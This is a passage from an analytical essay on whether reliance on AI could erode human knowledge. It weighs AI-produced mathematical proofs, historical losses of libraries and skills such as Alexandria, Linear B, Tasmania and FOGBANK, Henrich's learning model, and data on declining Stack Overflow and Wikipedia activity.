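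Shared training data causes a different problem, since the systems may all keep working but have the same gaps. If a remedy or repair technique never appeared on the web pages that every developer collects, asking a second chatbot won't help. Comparing answers from several systems catches mistakes that only one of them makes, but it can give people false confidence in a mistake that all the systems share.

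Competition also doesn't preserve human skills. A radiologist who has stopped reading X-rays gets out of practice whether her hospital uses one AI system or five. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that competition may even speed up the loss. So having many systems makes the failure of AI less likely, perhaps much less likely, but leaves people just as unprepared if it happens.

### Discoveries made by AI

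Kallel and El Louadi argue that AI can replenish general knowledge. Their leading example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines what it does. Finding one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, and biologists anywhere can look up the predictions, test them and build on them.

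Mathematics now provides a much larger example. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 percent of the families and solutions of special cases for another 27 percent.

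One of the most striking results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. The zeros that matter lie in a strip where a coordinate called the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, is that they all lie on the center line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a thin region at each edge, which narrows further up the strip. The model's 199-page paper claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetrical about the center line, none would lie below 1/8 either, which would rule out a quarter of the strip.

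This adds to knowledge only if it's correct. OpenAI released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, reports formal proofs for about 42 percent of the main results, which would be roughly 156 of the 372, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third.

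A Lean check guarantees that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but not that this statement is the problem mathematicians cared about. If a programmer writing a claim about all even numbers above 2 mistyped a condition so that no number met it, the claim would be trivially true and its proof would pass the check. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. They were more confident about the zeta result because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from a public library of Lean mathematics, and because someone else had repeated the check.

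The results without a Lean proof are less certain. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication. A sign error had invalidated the main argument of one, and the other two depended on it. The company revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI had held itself to a higher standard in August, when it supplied complete Lean proofs for all ten results it announced, according to Quartz (2026).

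Even if many of the unchecked proofs turn out to be wrong, AI has clearly found true theorems that people had failed to prove. That is strong evidence that it can do more than recycle what humans already know.

### Proofs that nobody yet understands

A correct proof might still add little to human knowledge if no human understands it. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the release, that apparently nobody had yet understood more than a few of the proofs, if any. One of them purportedly settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for most of her career. The new proof has a Lean certificate, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She had to ask OpenAI's Astra model what one crucial part meant,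 and it pieced the answer together from remarks scattered through the text.

Collas (2026) would say that such a paper delivers the wrong thing. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* describes theorems and proofs as "the residue of the work" and human understanding as the work's real product. A drafter of the Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles on mathematics and AI, takes a similar view in Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, which describes expanding human understanding as the primary goal of mathematics.

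This reply is persuasive about what mathematicians value, but its definition of human knowledge is too strict. For decades, mathematicians have relied on the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. No one person fully understood the proof, but different people understood different parts, and other mathematicians trusted them. By that standard, a result can belong to human knowledge as long as people can check and use it.

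AI has also protected knowledge of the classification, which people were at some risk of losing because only a few aging specialists knew their way around the proof. Quanta Magazine reports that in November 2026 a startup called Axiom Math announced that its AI had translated the entire proof into a form that a computer can check. In the process, the AI found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. An ordinary checking program can now recheck the proof without any AI, so mathematicians could still confirm that the theorem is true if every language model disappeared.

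However, they could not extend or repair the proof without understanding it, and that takes time. If one mathematician needed a month to absorb each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, reading them all would take about 60 years. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, warns in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* that proofs may soon arrive faster than people can review them. He thinks mathematicians would have a lasting role because they would still have to decide which results matter and how to present them.

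The discoveries also have limited bearing on collapse. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some uses would follow if people understood the ideas behind them. A protein structure is more immediately useful, but neither kind of discovery keeps engineers in practice at restarting a power grid. AI discoveries weaken the prediction that general knowledge will dwindle to nothing, but they do much less to weaken the argument from dependence. They would strengthen that argument if a society came to rely on discoveries that only AI could apply.

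### Earlier alarms, from Plato to the calculator

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written around 370 BC, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful, because they will stop exercising their memories, and that they will mistake the appearance of wisdom for wisdom itself. Kallel and El Louadi find the same fear in reactions to the printing press, the telephone and the internet. In their account, writing extended memory, printing spread knowledge to far more people, and the calculator raised the standard expected of mathematicians. They conclude that this long run of false alarms should make people think the alarm about AI is less likely to be true.

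A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of how much past false alarms about new technologies should count against the scenario. If something has failed to happen in *n* comparable cases, and nothing else is known, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). Counting writing, print, the telephone, the calculator and the internet as five false alarms gives 1/7, or about 14 percent. Twenty false alarms would give about 5 percent. The record is a reason for doubt, but it is too short to justify dismissing the idea. It is also only indirect evidence about collapse, because the earlier critics mostly predicted weaker memories and shallower learning, and hardly any expected civilization to break down.

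Socrates was partly right that writing would weaken memory. Few people today can recite a long epic from memory, as some ancient Greek performers could. But losing that skill did little harm, because writing preserved the poems at least as well as memory had.

It's less clear that people could give up reasoning in the same way. Kallel and El Louadi themselves point out that earlier tools mostly stored or transmitted the products of thought, while agentic AI can draw conclusions for people. Suppose a couple wants to know which of two mortgages is cheaper. A calculator will multiply the payments, but the couple has to decide what to multiply and whether to count the fees, and work out what happens if interest rates rise. A chatbot can do all of that and recommend a mortgage. The couple may then get a better loan without knowing why it's better.

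A critic can answer that people will move on to harder work, as they did after the calculator. Kallel and El Louadi suggest dividing knowledge into facts, procedures, an understanding of causes, and the ability to frame problems and judge answers. They argue that AI most easily replaces the recall of facts and routine procedures, and least easily replaces the ability to frame problems and judge answers. On this view, the couple would spend their time deciding whether to buy a house at all.

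OpenAI's work in mathematics makes even that division look less secure. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions the model answered were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them. They suspected the model had posed the questions itself. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, AI can also frame problems, and the precedent of the calculator is less reassuring than it seems.

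### Curiosity, status and pay

The economists' model of knowledge collapse assumes that people study because it helps them make better decisions. *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, an essay on Substack, accepts that AI can weaken this motive but objects that people have many others, including curiosity, vanity, play, competition and love of a craft. For example, millions of people still study chess, even though computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s.

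Mathematicians are now going through something similar, and their reactions are mixed. Aaronson describes a race to understand the new proofs, which suggests that curiosity and ambition survive even when a machine finds the answer first. Daniel Litt, a mathematics professor, is more worried, and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there is a chance of a world in which "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost." Enthusiasm alone won't pay for university posts or doctoral students, and a field without them has trouble training successors.

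People who learn out of curiosity or for status also prefer some skills to others. They will probably keep playing the violin, baking bread and studying prime numbers without being paid. Very few will learn to adjust the equipment that protects a substation, or to keep bacteria alive in a sewage works, for fun. A society could therefore have many skilled amateurs and still lack the people it needed in an emergency.

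Higher wages are supposed to correct shortages of skilled workers. *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge* argues that whatever remains scarce becomes more valuable. Its examples are mostly crafts, live performance and teaching, but a critic of the collapse scenario could extend the argument to technical work. If only a few people can repair a water pump, they can charge more, and the higher pay attracts trainees until the shortage ends.

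But scarcity raises pay only while someone needs the skill. Suppose an engineer inspects a pump for $500 and an AI system does the same inspection for $50. The water company has no reason to pay an engineer much more than $50, however few are left, so engineers' pay falls even as they become rare. If the AI then fails, the company would pay almost anything for an engineer, but the higher pay would come too late to help because a new engineer takes years to train.

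Wages can correct a shortage of skill only if somebody pays for the skill before the emergency. A company could do this voluntarily, but a rival that didn't would have lower costs. Regulators already require many hospitals to keep backup generators that rarely run, and they could likewise require water and power companies to keep enough trained engineers.

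## Do past losses of libraries and techniques support the comparison?

Writers who fear the collapse scenario often argue that civilizations have lost libraries and techniques before, so this one could too. A past case supports the full scenario only if losing knowledge brought the society down. If a society stopped keeping its records because it was already breaking up, the collapse caused the loss. The cited cases range from the library at Alexandria to a nuclear-weapons plant in Tennessee, and they differ a good deal on this point.

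### Alexandria's decaying scrolls

Ancient sources disagree on the popular story that one great fire destroyed the Library of Alexandria, which the Greek kings of Egypt founded in the early third century BC. Julius Caesar burned ships in the city's harbor in 48 BC, and Plutarch, writing about 150 years later, says that the flames spread and destroyed the library. Cassius Dio, writing later still, mentions only the burning of storehouses of grain and books near the docks. Some books evidently remained in Alexandria, because according to Suetonius the emperor Domitian, who ruled from AD 81 to 96, sent scribes there to replace texts that Rome had lost in its own fires.

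Other stories blame Christians or Caliph Omar for the loss of the Library of Alexandria. In about 391, Christians destroyed the temple of Serapis, which had once held a second collection, but the fullest accounts of the attack don't mention books. The story that Omar had the scrolls burned to heat the city's baths after the Arab conquest of 642 first appears more than five hundred years later. As the classicists Berti and Costa point out, accounts place the library's end at different times across six centuries, from Caesar's time to Muhammad's. This range of dates fits a long decline better than a single disaster.

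In *Alexandria*, the historian Roger Bagnall (2002) doubts that the library was ever as large as ancient writers claimed, with figures as high as 700,000 scrolls. He counts about 625 Greek authors known from before the end of the third century BC. Even at a generous 50 scrolls each, they would have filled only 31,250. To reach the ancient figures, the library would have needed a dozen or more copies of everything, or works by a huge number of authors whom no surviving text mentions.

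Bagnall also argues that the scrolls would have perished even without a fire. Papyrus can last for millennia in the Egyptian desert, but it decays in a damp coastal city, and readers wear it out. A library survives only if someone keeps recopying its scrolls. Suppose, for illustration, that it held 40,000 scrolls and each lasted 150 years. Its scribes would have had to replace about 270 a year, or five a week. A small staff could manage that, but if the money for scribes ran out for two centuries, almost nothing would be left.

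The library of Alexandria showed signs of trouble long before Caesar. In about 145 BC, King Ptolemy VIII drove many scholars out of the city in a political purge. According to a passage in Athenaeus, the exiles were poor and taught for a living in cities across the Greek world, where they trained many distinguished pupils. The purge hurt the library, but it spread the scholars' skills to places that had lacked them.

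No collapse followed the library's decline. The astronomer Claudius Ptolemy worked in Alexandria in the second century AD, and philosophers were still teaching there in the sixth. Contrary to the usual story, Bagnall argues that the region's later rulers lacked the will and the means to maintain a great library, and that an undamaged building full of rotting books would not have helped them. Works survived because people elsewhere had copies. Teachers needed Euclid's *Elements* and kept copying it for generations, but only fragments remain of the library's 120-scroll catalog of Greek literature.

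### The books that nobody copied into the new format

Between the late third and late sixth centuries, the Roman world lost far more books than one library could have held. Sophocles wrote more than 120 plays, and seven survive complete. Livy's history of Rome had 142 books, of which 35 remain.

During these centuries, readers gave up scrolls for the codex, the bound book with pages. A work survived the change only if somebody thought it worth the cost of a new copy. Teachers chose a few plays by each author for their pupils, and scribes mostly copied those, so this selection strongly affected which plays survived. Ten of Euripides's plays come from such a selection. Nine others, whose Greek titles all begin with letters from the same short stretch of the alphabet, survive only because part of a complete alphabetical edition was preserved by chance.

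The emperor Diocletian ordered the burning of Christian scriptures in 303, and Christian authorities later burned pagan and heretical works. Yet the scriptures Diocletian targeted are among the best-preserved texts of antiquity, because many communities owned copies and wanted more. Livy's work suffered greater losses through neglect.

Political collapse was an important cause of the loss in the western half of the Roman empire. As the state broke up, fewer rich households and schools could pay for books, although some educated people saved what they could. Cassiodorus, a retired official, founded the monastery of Vivarium, where monks copied manuscripts. The eastern half lost a great deal too, even though it had no such collapse. In the ninth century, Photius of Constantinople described about 280 books he had read, and roughly half of the works in them have since disappeared. The Crusaders'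 sack of the city in 1204 explains some of that loss, but a state can evidently lose much of its literature and keep functioning.

Scholars have recovered part of what Europe lost. Three of the eight books of Apollonius's treatise on conic sections survive only in Arabic translation. In 1906 the Danish scholar Johan Heiberg found a lost work by Archimedes under the text of a medieval prayer book, whose makers had scraped and reused the parchment. AI has also helped with this work. Contestants in the Vesuvius Challenge, a public competition, used machine learning to read parts of a still-rolled scroll that the eruption of AD 79 had turned to charcoal.

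### Linear B and its only employer

The loss of writing in Bronze Age Greece comes closer to the popular idea of a dark age. Palace officials in Mycenaean Greece kept accounts on clay tablets in a script now called Linear B, which had nearly 90 signs for syllables and many more for goods such as wool, oil and chariots. Around 1200 BC, fires destroyed most of the palaces. Nobody in mainland Greece seems to have written anything for roughly the next four hundred years.

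Here the palaces fell first, and their collapse fairly clearly caused the loss of writing. Archaeologists still argue over whether invasion, revolt, drought, earthquakes or something else destroyed the palaces, but the loss of writing is not among the proposed causes. Specialists in ancient handwriting can distinguish only a few dozen scribes at Pylos, one of the main centers, and these scribes seem to have used the script for little besides administration. When the palace economy ended, there was no longer a reason to hire scribes or train new ones.

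When Greece lost Linear B, it mainly lost a bookkeeping system. Poets had never depended on it and kept performing from memory. On Cyprus, Greek speakers kept using a related script for centuries. Mainland Greeks regained literacy in about the eighth century BC by adapting the Phoenician alphabet, which had fewer than 30 letters and was much easier to learn. Nobody could read Linear B again until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952. The tablets had survived because the fires that destroyed the palaces baked the clay.

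### Tasmania and the number of learners

Aboriginal Tasmanians had no writing, so every skill depended on one person learning it from another. Their ancestors probably walked from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) argues that this isolation caused them to lose their more difficult techniques.

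By the eighteenth century, when Europeans began to arrive, Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. They had lost, or had never developed, bone tools, fitted winter clothing, nets, fishing spears and boomerangs. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometers to the north had nearly everything in the Tasmanian kit and hundreds of other specialized tools. Bone tools provide the best evidence of actual loss. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and fifteen for every bone tool in layers about 4,000 years old. Later layers contain no bone tools. Stone tools, which are simpler to make, improved slightly over the same period.

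Henrich's model explains how some skills could improve while others disappeared. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. The typical learner falls short by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. But results vary, and a few people do better than the expert through luck or experiment. The amount of variation is β. (Formally, results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with its peak α below the expert's skill.) If N people try, the best of them lands on average β(0.577 + ln N) above that peak and becomes the expert whom the next generation copies. The average skill therefore changes in each generation by

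Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill grows only if the number of learners exceeds the threshold

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

A hard skill with α/β = 8 needs about 1,670 learners to keep improving, while an easier one with α/β = 5 needs about 83. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He removes the children, and also one sex because men and women did different work. This leaves about 1,000 learners for a given skill, or 800 without the older adults. A group of that size would keep improving at the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one. If the same people had still belonged to a network of 4,000 learners across southern Australia, both skills would have improved.

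Henrich did not measure α/β for any real tool, so the values here are only illustrations. Each extra unit of α/β multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. Because the threshold is so sensitive to unmeasured values, the model can show only that isolation might have caused the losses.

Other researchers think Tasmanians gave up these tools because they didn't need them. Grease and ochre may have protected the skin from the weather better than clothing did, and seals and seabirds may have been better food than fish. Henrich replies that the Yahgan and Ona of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder maritime climate and also hunted seals, but used nets, harpoons, sewn clothing and bone-tipped arrows that took fourteen steps to make. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had regular contact with the South American mainland. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia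 who had little contact with the mainland, had food-getting tools about as simple as the Tasmanians'.

The anthropologist Dwight Read, in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), denies that the loss was harmful. Read argues that Tasmanian tools were adequate for their tasks, and that people probably dropped a skill because they had changed how they got their food or which technology they used. People stop spending time learning a skill when the result is no longer worth it. Read (2012) later finds that neither the Tasmanian data nor data on fishing gear from Oceania fit Henrich's model.

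Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) reject the wider idea that population size explains the complexity of a culture. They argue that Henrich's model and a related one produce this effect only under implausible conditions, and that their predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic record. Henrich's model has more support from experiments. In a 2013 study in *Nature*, Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people learn to design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups lost less of what they had started with. So group size can matter in the way Henrich describes, but the experiment can't show whether it did at Rocky Cape.

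Neither side describes a collapse. Tasmanians lived on their island for thousands of years after the bone tools disappeared. The catastrophe came in the nineteenth century, when British colonization killed most of them through violence and disease and drove the survivors from their land.

### FOGBANK, which engineers learned to make again

Writers on lost knowledge cite FOGBANK, a material in American nuclear warheads, more than any other modern case. Retellings often exaggerate the loss, but GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, confirms that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had few records of the manufacturing process and had lost almost all its experts on it.

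The agency recognized this in 2000, when it began planning to refurbish the W76 warhead, and listed FOGBANK among the program's highest risks. It considered an easier substitute but abandoned it, partly because it had made FOGBANK before and was confident it could do so again. It planned to practise in a surviving pilot plant while contractors built a new factory. Then it moved money to other programs, the pilot work stopped for a time, and the factory opened about a year late, which halved the time left for relearning. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008.

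Only part of the $69 million that retellings give as the cost of rediscovery was spent on it. According to GAO, NNSA spent $22 million solving the production problems, $23 million developing a substitute, and $24 million keeping an assembly plant in Texas on standby, including keeping its technicians in practice. These are modest sums for a nuclear-weapons program.

In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA says that it never lost the recipe, that retirements complicated building a new plant, and that the new material was at least as good as the old. The agency has an obvious reason to deny forgetting how to make part of its weapons, but the two accounts are compatible if the recipe survived but the know-how did not. According to a Los Alamos journal article described in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used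 In Nukes*, staff had already reconstructed the process from historical records when they discovered the problem with the impurity.

Missing skill was only one cause of the trouble. GAO blames an unrealistic schedule and the agency's failure to follow its own risk plan. A commentator at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read the same findings as evidence that bad management mattered at least as much as the lack of trained people. Both explanations are relevant to AI, because a company that lets its experts leave may also overestimate how quickly it could replace them. NNSA had already drawn this lesson from a review of an earlier warhead program, which warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again."

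### Did losing knowledge ever cause a collapse?

The loss of knowledge did not bring down a society in any of these five cases. Linear B disappeared because the palaces had fallen. The end of the western Roman Empire sped up the loss of books, but the eastern empire lost books without falling. Alexandria, Tasmania and the United States lost knowledge that a working society could do without.

A better precedent for the scenario is what happened to the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, a community of at most a few hundred people. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich describe it in *The Cultural Niche* (2011). In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people who knew how to make the most important equipment. The survivors could no longer build the long entrances that keep a snow house warm. They also could not make kayaks, bows or fishing spears, so they could no longer hunt caribou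 or catch the fish they had relied on. None of them managed to reinvent these things, and their numbers apparently declined for decades. In about 1862 they met Inuit from around Baffin Island who still knew the techniques, and quickly relearned them.

In that case the loss of skill probably did cause deaths. The community needed the equipment to eat and keep warm, it had no other way to get food of that kind, and nobody nearby could teach the survivors. The epidemic also killed people directly, so the lost skills can't explain the whole decline. A modern collapse would require the same conditions worldwide, since a single country could get help from abroad, as the Polar Inuit eventually did. The danger would be much greater if every country had handed the work to the same few AI systems and let its own specialists go.

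Some writers are more pessimistic. The anonymous poster who wrote about FOGBANK on a forum considers the episode typical, and argues that modern knowledge looks stable only because people haven't yet had time to lose it. The programmer Jonathan Blow made a related argument about software in a 2019 talk, *Preventing the Collapse of Civilization*. He argued that technology gets worse unless each generation works hard to pass it on, and that many programmers now depend on layers of code they don't understand.

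Blow and the forum post are both right that knowledge needs continual effort to survive, as Alexandria's scrolls did. But a list of famous losses doesn't show how common loss is, because people seldom write about skills that were passed on without interruption, such as making bread, glass or iron. The forum post also argues that telecommunications made knowledge much safer by letting people keep copies in many places at once, which weakens its case. And one of Blow's examples is the Bronze Age palaces, which collapsed before people lost writing.

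### What carries over to AI

The historical cases support part of the dependence argument. Knowledge has usually disappeared because people stopped paying for copies or training successors, and rarely because an enemy set out to destroy it. The cases also confirm that written instructions are a weak substitute for practitioners. NNSA, for example, had records but still needed years of trial and error.

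Late antiquity offers a closer parallel than the fire at Alexandria. When readers moved from scrolls to the codex, works that scribes did not copy into the new format slowly vanished. People are now moving from books and web pages to chatbots, and material that the models omit, such as the herbal remedies in Dennison's essay, may lose its readers in the same way. But a digital file that nobody reads can survive for as long as someone maintains the server, at very little cost per file, whereas a scroll rotted if nobody recopied it.

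Texts also exist in many more copies now than in the past. Suppose an upheaval has a 90 percent chance of destroying each copy of a book, independently of the others. With five copies, the chance of losing them all is about 59 percent. With 50 it is about 0.5 percent, and with 1,000 it is practically zero. Copies share some risks, since a change of format can make all of them hard to use at once, but few texts that matter to a modern society exist in only five copies.

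The advantage in number of learners is less secure. The world has more than ten million doctors, while Henrich's Tasmanians had at most about a thousand people learning any one skill. But what matters is how many people are learning a particular technique, and a modern economy divides work so finely that this number can be very small. The number of people learning to make FOGBANK had fallen close to zero in a country of more than 280 million. Many essential skills, such as restarting a national grid or making the machines that print computer chips, may depend on groups smaller than the population of prehistoric Tasmania.

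The most important change is that a record can now answer questions. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that a written text can only repeat itself when a reader questions it. Nobody could read Linear B, for example, for half a century after archaeologists dug up the first large archive of tablets in 1900. A language model can explain an unfamiliar term, adapt a procedure to the equipment at hand and suggest why an attempt went wrong. A group of survivors with a working model and a good set of manuals would be far better off than the Polar Inuit were in the 1830s. However, a model couldn't have looked up the impurity in FOGBANK, since nobody had written it down, although it might have suggested looking for one. A model also can't help if the emergency is that the model itself has stopped working.

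### Henrich's formula with AI in it

Henrich's model describes people copying people, so applying it to AI is an inference. The inference is useful because AI could change all three quantities in the formula. The table below again uses invented numbers, and it gives the change in skill as a multiple of β's value before AI.

| | Active learners (N) | α | β | Threshold (N*) | Change in skill per generation |
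|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4,000 | 8 | 1 | 1,670 | +0.87 |
| AI does the work and most people stop learning it | 1,200 | 8 | 1 | 1,670 | −0.33 |
| AI also teaches the remaining learners well | 1,200 | 7 | 1 | 620 | +0.67 |
| AI teaches well, but teaches everyone the same way | 1,200 | 7 | 0.8 | 3,540 | −0.87 |

If AI takes over the work and 70 percent of learners give up, the group falls below its threshold and the skill declines. Hard skills are the most at risk. An easier skill, with α/β = 5, would still improve with 1,200 learners, or even with 100.

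Better teaching has the opposite effect. An AI tutor that watches a trainee's hands and corrects her mistakes would make copying more faithful, which lowers α. In the table, reducing α from 8 to 7 outweighs the loss of 2,800 learners, because the formula uses only the logarithm of the number of learners. A tenfold increase in learners adds just 2.3 times β to the change in skill.

In the last row, the tutor is as accurate as before, but everyone learns the same method from it, so their results vary less and fewer people find something better than the expert's way. Skill then falls faster than it would with no tutor. The similarity of AI answers could therefore matter for practical skills as well as for opinions, and an AI tutor that encouraged trainees to experiment might be safer than one that corrected every departure from the standard method.

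The formula leaves out written and filmed records. In the model, learners can copy only the best living practitioner, so once a skill has declined for a few generations, they can't learn from the better practitioners who came before. A trainee today can watch a film of a surgeon who died thirty years ago. That should slow any decline, though a film gives no feedback and shows only what the camera recorded.

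Read's explanation of the Tasmanian case may fit AI better than Henrich's. People would stop practising a skill because AI gave them an easier way to get the same result, just as, on Read's account, Tasmanians stopped making tools that were no longer worth the effort. That choice is reasonable as long as the easier way works. But someone who gives up a skill to AI usually depends on a company to keep the replacement running, whereas a Tasmanian who gave up fishing could go on hunting seals without anyone's permission.

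## Do people who use AI stop learning and sharing?

The history of lost skills shows what can happen when too few people learn something, but not whether AI is having that effect now. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have studied two questions that bear on this. The lost-incentive route to collapse depends on whether people still share what they work out, and the dependence route depends on whether people who get help from AI can still do the work without it.

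### The emptying of Stack Overflow

Most of the evidence on sharing comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free and anyone can read the answers.

Stack Overflow was shrinking before ChatGPT existed, from about 110,000 posts a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, so comparing post counts from before and after its release wouldn't isolate ChatGPT's effect. Instead, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were for mathematics, which early ChatGPT did badly, and two were programming sites for users in Russia and China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. Anything that affected all five sites, such as a holiday, would cancel out.

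Over the first six months, posting on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15 percent relative to the other sites, and by the end of April 2023 the gap had reached about 25 percent. The researchers consider 25 percent a minimum, because some people on the comparison sites were probably using ChatGPT too. Votes on posts hardly changed, so there is little sign that only the worst posts disappeared.

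People who had posted before accounted for most of the fall. First-time posts dropped by about 8 percent, posts by people with up to 100 earlier posts by about 22 percent, and posts by people with more than 100 by about 15 percent. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, used a different method and found a similar overall fall, but a sharp drop among new users. The disagreement matters because a community needs newcomers to replace the people who leave.

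Since then, users have almost stopped asking questions on the site. They asked 1.34 million in 2022, about 109,000 in 2025 and only 12,322 in the first seven months of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*, which took its figures from the site's public database. The monthly total fell from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014 to 1,442 in July 2026. These figures exclude deleted questions and don't count people who only read the site, where roughly 24 million questions are still available.

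AI isn't the only cause of Stack Overflow's decline. The yearly number of questions had already fallen by 39 percent between 2016 and 2022, and many newcomers found the site unfriendly. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg adds that the site's moderators went on strike in 2023, and warns against attributing everything after 2022 to AI. The comparison with similar sites is the best evidence that ChatGPT had a separate effect, but it ends in May 2023. Researchers can't simply extend it, because language models have since become good at mathematics and available in Russia and China. AI is the obvious explanation for the much larger fall since then, but the evidence for it is weaker.

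The first questions programmers stopped asking were the easy ones. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied more than two million questions about 30 programming languages and estimated that by November 2025 the number of questions was about 80 percent below its earlier trend. They also used an AI classifier, which they had checked against human ratings, to rate the difficulty of a sample of questions about Python, the site's most common language. The share of basic questions fell from about 33 percent to 7 percent, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 percent.

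Advanced questions can become rarer even as their share of all questions grows. If Python questions also fell by 80 percent, every 100 became 20, and the number of advanced ones fell from 15 to about 11. The larger share may therefore not support critics of the collapse scenario, who expect people to move on to harder problems.

Some hard questions did become more common at first. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a working paper by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, who counted a question as novel if it combined topic labels that had never appeared together before. In the months after ChatGPT's release, questions on familiar topics fell by about 10,700 a month, while novel ones rose by about 1,700. That increase can't have lasted, because by July 2026 the whole site was getting fewer than 1,500 questions a month.

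### Wikipedia has fewer readers but more edits

Evidence from Wikipedia is weaker, partly because activity there has declined much less. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared activity in twelve languages before and after ChatGPT's release. Page views were significantly lower afterward only in Swedish. Visitor numbers fell in four languages, but three of these were Farsi, Russian and Vietnamese, which the researchers had chosen because ChatGPT was unavailable where people speak them. Something other than ChatGPT must have caused at least some of those falls.

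A total for a whole language could still hide a decline in the articles that ChatGPT can best replace. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) looked for such a decline in 2,206 popular, recently created English articles. Their co-authors included Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, two of the economists behind the model of knowledge collapse. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write an encyclopedia article for each title and measured how closely it matched the real one. In their first six months online, articles that GPT-3.5 could imitate well lost about 29,000 views a month relative to the others.

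The decline in views was relative. Views of the well-imitated articles hardly changed, and the gap opened mainly because views of the other articles rose. Attributing the gap to ChatGPT assumes that both groups would otherwise have risen together, which is plausible because they moved together before the release. For edits, the estimated gap was about seven a month and not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the study is much better evidence of lost readers than of lost contributors.

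More recently, Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, said that human page views had fallen by roughly 8 percent in a year, and blamed generative AI and social media (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). The foundation discovered the fall only after improving its bot detection, because it had been counting some bots as people. Telling the two apart is a large task, since automated programs viewed Wikipedia pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, according to Pew Research Center.

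404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation worries losing readers will eventually mean losing writers. Many volunteers start as readers who notice a mistake and correct it, but someone who gets the same mistake from a chatbot can't edit the answer.

But the number of newcomers was falling long before chatbots. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), an essay that a former chair of the foundation's board wrote with AI help, reports that new registrations fell from about 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the number of edits rose by 37 percent. Henner doubts that AI summaries are the main reason Wikipedia has lost readers and puts more weight on younger people's habit of scrolling through short fragments. In Henner's view, Wikipedia's articles are better than ever, but their upkeep increasingly depends on a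 small group of experienced editors who would be hard to replace.

### Lost, or moved out of sight?

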